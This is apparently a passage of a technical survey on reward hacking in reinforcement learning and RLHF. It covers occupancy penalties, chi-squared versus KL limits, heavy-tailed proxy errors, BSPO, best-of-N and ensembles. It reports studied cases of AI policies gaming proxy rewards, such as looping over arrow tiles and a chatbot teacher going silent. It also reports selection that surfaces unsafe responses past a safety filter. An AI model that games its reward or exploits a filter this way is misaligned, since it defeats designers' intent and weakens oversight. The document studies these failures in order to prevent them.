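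Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$, and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If its divergence from the base policy is 1, the true reward rises by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is $(1 - 1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8.

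The largest gain the bound can guarantee is smaller for a less accurate proxy, despite the factor $1/r$, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 1, the largest guaranteed gain is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5.

The bound also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single decision, for which the chi-squared divergence is $1/q - 1$. If proxy scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, choosing from the top half guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations, choosing from the top quarter guarantees 0.29, and choosing from the top tenth guarantees no gain. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, choosing from the top tenth would gain 1.4 standard deviations. The bound is lower because it also has to cover proxies that fail badly on a few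 high-scoring actions, which a correlation of 0.8 allows.

Maximising the right-hand side of the bound is equivalent to maximising

$$\tilde J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi,d^{\pi_0})}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The base policy scores zero on the bound, so the policy that maximizes the bound scores at least zero and can't be worse than the base policy. It may be no better, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive lower bound.

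The weight $\lambda$ depends on the correlation, which designers can't measure without some access to the true reward. For a reward model, they can use its error to bound the correlation. If the model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8. For a designed reward, someone has to judge how well the formula tracks what they want in ordinary situations. Estimating this single number is still easier than supplying the margin $w(s,a)$ for every state.

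### Similar actions, different states

Many methods, including the standard way of training chatbots, penalise a policy for acting differently from a base policy in each state. This can fail, as it does in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose experiment, where an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. The agent learns to give slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy would. The base policy might have chosen any one of these doses, but the shortfall accumulates and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

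They also prove that, for a large family of divergences including KL and chi-squared, no penalty on the average difference in actions can guarantee an improvement. In their construction, the agent can leave a good state only for a bad one, where it stays permanently. Suppose the base policy leaves the good state 1% of the time and a new policy leaves it 2% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts in the good state spends 50% of its discounted time in the bad state under the base policy and 66% under the new one. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action choices is only about 0.001. If the horizon is ten times as long and both exit rates are ten times lower, the shift in time spent in the bad state is the same size, but the average KL divergence is about ten times smaller. A penalty weight that works for one horizon will therefore fail for a longer one.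 The chi-squared divergence between the shares of time spent in the two states is about 0.11 in both cases.

### Estimating where a policy goes

A program can compute the probability of an action directly from the policy, but not the share of time the policy will spend in a state. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), estimates it with a second network called a discriminator. Each round has four steps:

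1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions each one visits.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy a state-action pair came from. At its best, its output is the logarithm of $d^\pi(s,a)/d^{\pi_0}(s,a)$.
3. Use that output to estimate the chi-squared divergence, and subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each pair:

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

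4. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

If the divergence is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.6 proxy standard deviations, a state-action pair that the new policy visits ten times as often as the base policy loses 3 standard deviations of reward, while a pair that both visit equally often loses 0.3. This penalty is close to CQL's, but it compares shares of time instead of action probabilities, so it also penalizes reaching unfamiliar states through a series of ordinary actions. Unlike the offline methods, ORPO has to run the policy in the environment or a simulator to measure how often it visits each pair.

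For a KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio instead, so it charges far less for very large ratios.

### Results in five environments

The experiments covered five tasks where optimising the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. In each task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy.

- **Traffic:** This is the on-ramp simulator from earlier, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
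- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost. The base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
- **Glucose:** The true reward is the patient's health. The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.
- **Chatbot:** The proxy is a small reward model, and a much larger one stands in for the true reward. The base policy is a language model that has learned from example answers.
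- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The base policy is a good one with 10% random actions.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
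|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
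| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose results fit the theory best. No action penalty beat the base policy at any weight the researchers tried, while both occupancy penalties came close to the result of training on the true reward. In traffic, where action penalties already worked well, the occupancy penalties added little. The best penalised policies kept about a fifth of the attainable improvement in the pandemic task and most or all of it in the other three control tasks.

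These are the scores at each method's best penalty weight, and finding that weight required the true reward. The scores depended heavily on the weight. In traffic, reducing the weight of the chi-squared occupancy penalty to a quarter of its best value lowered the score from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as bad as having no penalty. In the glucose task, the largest weight should have been the safest, but it scored −113.3, well below the base policy. The theory rules this out for an exact optimiser, so the approximations in the algorithm must be responsible. The penalty can be unstable in practice, and the researchers had to clip it because training runs without clipping ended in numerical errors.

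The chatbot has no separate occupancy result because the two kinds of penalty are the same when a policy gives a single answer to each prompt, so the comparison is only between KL and chi-squared. Their best scores were close, but chi-squared was less sensitive to its weight. It beat the base policy at weights spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so only at two neighbouring settings, about a factor of three apart. When a separate language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's, the chatbots trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs. The median with KL was similar, but in one run the chatbot won only 12% of the time. A chi-squared penalty can also help select among sampled answers without further training.

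### Rare, enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more basic weakness in KL penalties, which depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. A proxy reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero.

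Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy, but very rarely does something with an enormous proxy reward. Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The table shows two ways to raise the average proxy reward by at least about 10.

| What the new policy does | Base probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 1,000 in 1% of cases | 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 100,000 |
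| Exceeds 100,000 in 0.01% of cases | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.002 | 10,000,000 |

The rarer and larger an error is, the smaller the KL penalty for exploiting it. With an exponential tail, the first option would have a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues point out that moving from actions to occupancy measures doesn't help here, because the weakness is in the KL divergence itself. A chi-squared limit caps the gain at $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so it blocks this exploit as long as the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy is finite. If the tails are heavy enough to make the standard deviation infinite, the chi-squared limit fails too. So Laidlaw and colleagues' switch to occupancy measures deals with small actions that add up, while their switch to chi-squared deals with rare but very large errors.

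If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy has almost the same true reward, so the designers miss the improvement they hoped for but end up hardly worse off than before. However, if the base policy has a heavy-tailed risk of extremely bad outcomes, a policy can make those outcomes much more common with negligible KL divergence.

Rewards from two open reward models appeared light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with one of them. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors. Designed rewards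 can be heavy-tailed, as trading profits are, and capping those profits would remove the agent's reason to care about very large losses.

Light-tailed error isn't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that a weak KL penalty leads to high true reward if the error is both light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Language models still get worse when training pushes a reward model's score too high, which suggests that real errors are not independent.

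### When the base policy is itself a prediction

All of these bounds measure distance from a policy that designers can trust. For language models, the base policy is usually a network that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a policy can stay close to such a predictor without staying close to what people would write.

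The problem begins with the direction of the KL divergence. Training makes a predictor unlikely to give a low probability to things people do, but it may still give some probability to things people never do. An agent can then do those things far more often, and the penalty reflects only how low the predictor's probability is. If people never take an action but the predictor gives it a 5% chance, the penalty for always taking it is $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against people's actual behavior.

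Familiar situations provide enough data to remove most of this doubt, but new ones don't. The formal argument considers an ideal Bayesian predictor that weighs every possible program, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates people well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then maximises the proxy reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the data can't distinguish them. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second program keeps at least $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the first.

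An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second program, with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over the rest of its life. The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe KL limit more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. A chi-squared penalty would be far larger for the same switch, up to about a million for 20 bits, but they didn't examine that option. They showed that total variation distance, the measure in MOPO's proof, would be worse than KL. With a total variation limit of 0.01, an agent can move 1% of its probability to whatever maximises the proxy, even if the trusted policy would never do it.

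The experiment used the language model Mixtral to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learner played the teacher, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The base policy was Mixtral's own prediction of what the teacher would say. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, which the network's design made impossible to exceed.

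The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to reply with nothing, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost none. The 20-nat teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the same length. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

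A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the predictor would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the predictor probably overestimates how likely silence is. They didn't measure this, and the harm was mild. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns reward. But it does show that the *total* KL divergence matters more than the average per token. When they made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, the average per token fell, but silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20.

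The proposed replacement applies pessimism to the base policy. It keeps the set of models that remain plausible given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The pessimistic probabilities are 50%, 30% and 0%. These add up to 80%, so the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 20% of cases.

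If the set of plausible models contains the true model of the trusted person, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and it cannot take an action the person would never take. This applies the lower confidence bound to the probability that a trusted person would do something, rather than to a reward. The probability of asking for help also tends to zero, because the sum of its cubes over time is finite. But nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues say that several separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

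### Language models that act over many steps

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, penalties on actions and on visited states are equivalent. With KL divergence, this holds even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. For example, an agent that edits files can reach the same file system through many different commands, and a command may have unpredictable results.

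The designer of an occupancy penalty for such an agent would have to decide what counts as a state. If a state is the whole transcript, two agents that do the same work in different words never share a state, and the penalty mostly measures differences in wording. If a state is the contents of the files, the penalty ignores wording, but also anything the agent did outside those files.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied multi-step agents in text versions of small grid worlds. In one, the agent should complete laps of a track, and the proxy gives reward for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. Language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on the proxy, with a KL term at a fixed weight of 0.01. They learned to step back and forth over one arrow. For the two largest models, the proxy reward reached about 22 while the true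 reward ended near 0, against a maximum of about 50. Before training, both rewards were low and there was no such gap between them.

An occupancy penalty looks suited to this case. Each step in the loop is an ordinary move, but the agent spends nearly all its time on two tiles, whereas an agent that completes laps spreads its time over the whole track. However, Çağatan and Zhao used only the KL term and didn't vary its weight, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested language models only on single answers. Neither set of experiments shows whether an occupancy penalty would have prevented the loop.

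Such a penalty would also need a better base policy than the one these agents started from. The untrained models rarely completed laps, so staying close to them would at best have prevented the loop, without producing the intended behaviour. A more capable model isn't necessarily safe either, since GPT-5-mini fell into the same two-tile loop without any training on the task. A penalty for departing from its behaviour would have preserved the loop.

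## Confining language models to responses the reward model knows

Keeping a language model close to a base policy guards only indirectly against the reward model's errors, because the base policy may produce responses that the reward model can't judge and may rarely produce others that it judges well. The responses used to train the reward model are more direct evidence of where its scores deserve trust. Language models are a simpler case than robots in one respect. Adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text, so only the reward is uncertain, not the environment.

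### From comparisons to a score to maximise

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $R(x,y)$, which scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, to people's choices between pairs of responses. Training uses the same formula for those choices as Zhan and colleagues, and minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

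Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The score arrives with the last token. The second is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $N$ responses to the prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

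### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) brings the support constraint from offline learning into RLHF. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, treat the responses in the reward model's training data as if a behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ had written them. For any text so far, $\pi_\beta$ gives the probability of each next token. BSPO changes the Bellman backup to

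$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \pi_\beta(a|s)>0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ comes from the reward model and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest total reward possible. Unsupported tokens therefore get the worst possible value, whatever score the finished response would receive.

The values converge, as they do with ordinary backups. If the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as they would be without the change. CQL, in contrast, also adjusts the values of recorded actions according to how often the policy takes them. Dai and colleagues prove that repeatedly choosing the highest-valued tokens improves the policy each round until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

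"Best" here means best according to the reward model, so BSPO solves the same constrained problem as the offline agents trained on wrong rewards.

For text, the constraint also keeps familiar actions from leading to unfamiliar states, at least in theory. A language model's state includes everything it has written, so if every token has a positive probability given the text before it, the whole response does too.

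### How well support predicts the reward model's accuracy

To check that unsupported tokens matter, Dai and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO and collected the responses it produced. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then paired each collected response with the starting model's response to the same prompt and tested whether the small and large reward models gave the higher score to the same response.

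The small model was right on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would get 50%. Two repeat runs gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. The gap appeared in all three runs, though its size varied by about a factor of two. Some of it may come from timing, because unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find responses that the reward model overrates.

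In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against reward models of three sizes. With most of the other methods, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score eventually fell. With BSPO, both scores kept rising, and the large model's score ended higher than with any other method. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply under the methods that failed and stayed low under BSPO. BSPO also moved the chatbot further from the starting model, in KL divergence, than methods with only a KL penalty could before their true performance fell.

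In a separate test without the artificial judge, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model directly on a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o compare the resulting chatbots' answers. The table shows how often each chatbot beat the starting model.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
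| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

### A threshold in place of zero

The theory separates tokens with zero probability from all others, but a language model gives every token some probability, so Dai and colleagues use a cutoff. They train one network to output both the reward and the next-token probabilities, and count a token as unsupported if its probability is below 0.0001. Cutoffs of 0.00001 and 0.000001 also worked well. Progress was slower at 0.001, which probably excluded some good tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably allowed some bad ones.

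A threshold weakens the guarantee about whole responses. A 200-token response can pass even if every token is a one-in-a-thousand choice, which makes the whole text very unusual. A threshold also wrongly rejects more of the behaviour policy's own responses as they get longer. If the tokens below the threshold had a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, 63% of the policy's 200-token responses would contain at least one and count as unsupported.

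Using the threshold also means assuming that a token's probability indicates whether the reward model can score the response reliably. Cohen and colleagues' argument about predictors applies here, since a network can give noticeable probability to text that no one in its data would write. Other measures of familiarity have problems too. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured the distance between the reward model's internal representation of a response and the average representation of its training data. Policies penalized more heavily for departing from their starting model wrote responses closer to that average, yet an ensemble of reward models was more uncertain about those responses. The paper attributes this partly to the responses' low diversity.

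Prompts can be unfamiliar as well. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for a prompt unlike any in the comparisons, there may be no response the reward model can score accurately. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, deals with this by leaving instruction-following and agentic prompts out of its RLHF stage, because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether a response met complex constraints.

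Developers could instead leave the policy unconstrained and correct the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the policy's current responses. This needs no new comparisons, but it can't provide evidence about responses unlike any in the existing comparisons.

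### Why more samples can give a worse answer

Best-of-N needs no training, but it can exploit a reward model, as reinforcement learning can. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The risk grows with the number of candidates, as it does with noisy value estimates.

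Suppose a language model gives a weak answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time and a broken one 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the weak answer 0.5 and the good one 0.8, but gives the broken one a score of 1 when its true value is 0. With 10 samples, best-of-N returns the broken answer 1% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.69, up from 0.53 for a single sample. This average peaks at 0.76 with 35 samples. With 1,000 samples, best-of-N returns the broken answer 63% of the time and the average falls to 0.29. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding the peak, but it requires true scores for some responses.

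Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this trade-off into a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. For a comparison policy $\pi^*$, let $C$ be the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the responses that $\pi^*$ gives, where $\pi_0$ is the base model. This equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N does worse than $\pi^*$ by at most

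$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term covers the risk that the samples contain no good response, which falls as $N$ grows. The second covers the reward model's errors. Best-of-N returns any response at most $N$ times as often as the base model does, so it can raise the average squared error by at most a factor of $N$. The same limit applies to a quantilizer that picks from the top $1/N$ of the base distribution.

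The number of samples, $N$, controls both how thoroughly best-of-$N$ searches and how far it can stray from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that this can make even the best choice of $N$ worse than necessary.

### Charging for every change in frequency

Huang and colleagues separate these two roles. Their method, inference-time pessimism, aims for the distribution $p$ over responses that maximises

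$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\chi^2(p,\pi_0)$$

The solution is

$$p(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{R(x,y)-c}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a cutoff chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below the cutoff disappear. Above it, a response's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and never by a factor of more than $(R_{\max}-c)/\lambda$. A KL penalty would make the growth exponential.

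The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses, score them, and find the $c$ at which the average of $\max(0,(R-c)/\lambda)$ over the sample is 1.
2. Draw more responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to its value of $\max(0,(R-c)/\lambda)$, scaled so that a response with the highest possible score is always accepted.
3. Return the first accepted response. If none of $N$ draws is accepted, return one further draw.

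In the example with the broken answer, $\lambda = 0.02$ gives a cutoff of 0.602. The procedure never accepts a weak answer, accepts a good one about half the time, and always accepts a broken one. It needs about 20 draws on average. It returns the broken answer 2% of the time, and more computation doesn't change that percentage.

The table compares this with best-of-N and with an idealised version of BSPO that always gives the highest-scoring supported answer.

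| Method | Chance of the broken answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| Best of 35 | 3.4% | 0.76 |
| Best of 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |
| Chi-squared, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.6% | 0.61 |
| Chi-squared, $\lambda = 0.02$ | 2.0% | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 21% | 0.63 |
| BSPO, broken answer unsupported | 0% | 0.80 |
| BSPO, broken answer supported | 100% | 0.00 |

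BSPO gives the best result if the broken answer is outside the support and the worst if it is inside. It can give the good answer every time because it doesn't penalize that answer for being rare. The chi-squared penalty applies to every change in frequency, including the shift to the good answer, whose score is correct. It limits the damage without identifying the broken answer, but only at a suitable weight. The best weight depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which designers usually don't know.

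### Is the chi-squared penalty optimal?

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss much smaller than $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and that inference-time pessimism with the right weight matches this bound up to a constant factor. The best guarantee for best-of-N is roughly $(R_{\max}\,C\,\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed loss is 0.04 for pessimism and 0.12 for best-of-N. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ does nearly as well as pessimism if the comparison policy never makes any response much more common than $C$ times its base frequency.

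Their experiments used mathematics and science questions, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Across twelve combinations of task and reward model, pessimism had the higher average in eight, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used its best weight but didn't tune $N$. They suspect the gap was small because each answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does well in that case.

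In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the practical importance of the result. Block also worked on the original paper. The two point out that, in its experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ mostly did better than pessimism, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. They also measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen response to one from the base model. By that measure, well-tuned best-of-N is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a simple alternative that selects from the top fraction of responses.

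The two results are compatible because they count losses differently. Win rate suits reward models because people's comparisons show which response is better but not by how much. But it counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. For rare but very harmful responses, average reward is the more relevant measure, though it is harder to define. According to both papers, best-of-N is open to reward hacking when $N$ is too large.

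### Errors on ordinary responses

Neither method can help much if the reward model is wrong about common responses. In a modified example, the base model gives a weak answer 70% of the time, a good one 10% and a flattering one 20%. The reward model gives the flattering answer a score of 0.9, but its true value is 0.3. BSPO always produces the flattering answer, and so does the chi-squared method at $\lambda = 0.02$. Both therefore have an average true value of 0.3, less than the base model's 0.49. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the chi-squared method still produces the flattering answer 73% of the time and averages 0.43.

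In the formal results, $\varepsilon$ includes such errors, and the guarantee weakens as they grow. BSPO's guarantee doesn't account for them, because it concerns the reward model's own score. Dai and colleagues say they assume a well-trained reward model, but theirs was wrong about a quarter of the time even on supported pairs.

These errors are common in practice. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness, agreement with the user and an authoritative tone among the traits that reward models overrate because they often appeared in responses people approved of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models' scores for preferred solutions to mathematics problems varied substantially with length, even on test data similar to their training data, where longer solutions scored lower.

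Confining the policy to supported responses may still prevent the extreme forms of such a bias. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PPO's responses grew almost to the maximum length, while BSPO's stayed moderate without any explicit length control. *Rufus-Air* subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the reward, which works for a bias the developers already know about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism to the scores used in best-of-N.

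### When selection exploits a safety filter

Many systems add a safety filter, a second learned model that removes responses it classifies as unsafe before best-of-N picks the highest-scoring one left. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that this selection can exploit the filter's errors as well as the reward model's. If 1% of a model's responses are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above every safe response, best-of-N returns an unsafe response 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. A more accurate filter only raises the number of samples this takes. If one response in a million is of this kind, about three million samples give a 95% chance of returning one.

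The outcome depends on which responses get the highest scores. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 714 harmful prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. With the reward model Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

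The responses and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the ranking. With 256 samples, only 1.6% of cases had no safe response to choose from. In the rest of the failures, an unsafe response outscored every safe one that had passed the filter.

A chi-squared penalty limits how much selection can amplify the filter's errors. If a share $\kappa$ of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe, the share after selection is at most

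$$\kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures the divergence from the filtered responses. For $\kappa = 1\%$ and a divergence of 4, the limit is about 21%, however many samples the system draws. But the penalty can't remove unsafe responses that have already passed, and it isn't always the safer choice. With Skywork, the penalised method chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more than best-of-N did, because Skywork's highest scores tended to go to safe responses and the penalty made less use of them.

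BSPO's support test is also a learned filter, so it could have the same problem. It can wrongly pass responses that the reward model can't score reliably, and training rewards the policy for producing the ones with inflated scores. Reinforcement learning may find these responses faster than best-of-N, because each update steers the policy towards responses that scored well before. Wachi and colleagues expect such adaptive search to exploit filters more strongly than independent sampling does, but neither their theory nor their experiments cover it.

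## Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Limits on a policy can hold back good answers as well as bad ones. Developers can instead leave the policy unrestricted and lower the scores that are less reliable. This uses the penalised reward $r - \lambda u$ from model-based offline learning, but $u$ now has to measure uncertainty about the reward instead of the environment. If the penalty is large wherever the reward model's scores are too high, a policy can maximise the corrected reward without any further limit, but finding such a $u$ is hard.

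### Several reward models instead of one

The oldest approach trains an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$. Developers can take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average:

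$$\bar R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y)-\bar R(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose five models all score an honest answer 1. Four of them score a broken answer 0, and the fifth scores it 10. Averaging selects the broken answer, because its mean score is 2. Its lowest score is 0, and its variance-penalised score at $\lambda = 0.5$ is $2 - 8 = -6$, so both cautious rules select the honest answer. Taking the lowest score prevents overestimates as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

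Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. For an ensemble, it is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i(x,y)/\beta}\Big)$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the formula expands into a series, and the variance rule keeps only its first two terms, the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution but can be very inaccurate otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives the broken answer 0.22, while the two-term version gives −6, which is lower than any model's score. That error is harmless for a broken answer, but if four models score a good answer 1 and the fifth scores it 11, the two-term version gives it −5, and it ranks below an answer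 that every model scores 0.

### Errors that every model shares

The 2023 experiments on combining scores used synthetic preference labels and had encouraging results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

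The accuracy of the 25 models on held-out comparisons of summaries had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining chose among 16 candidate summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary data can therefore disagree about the responses that selection favours, and an ensemble needs this disagreement to work.

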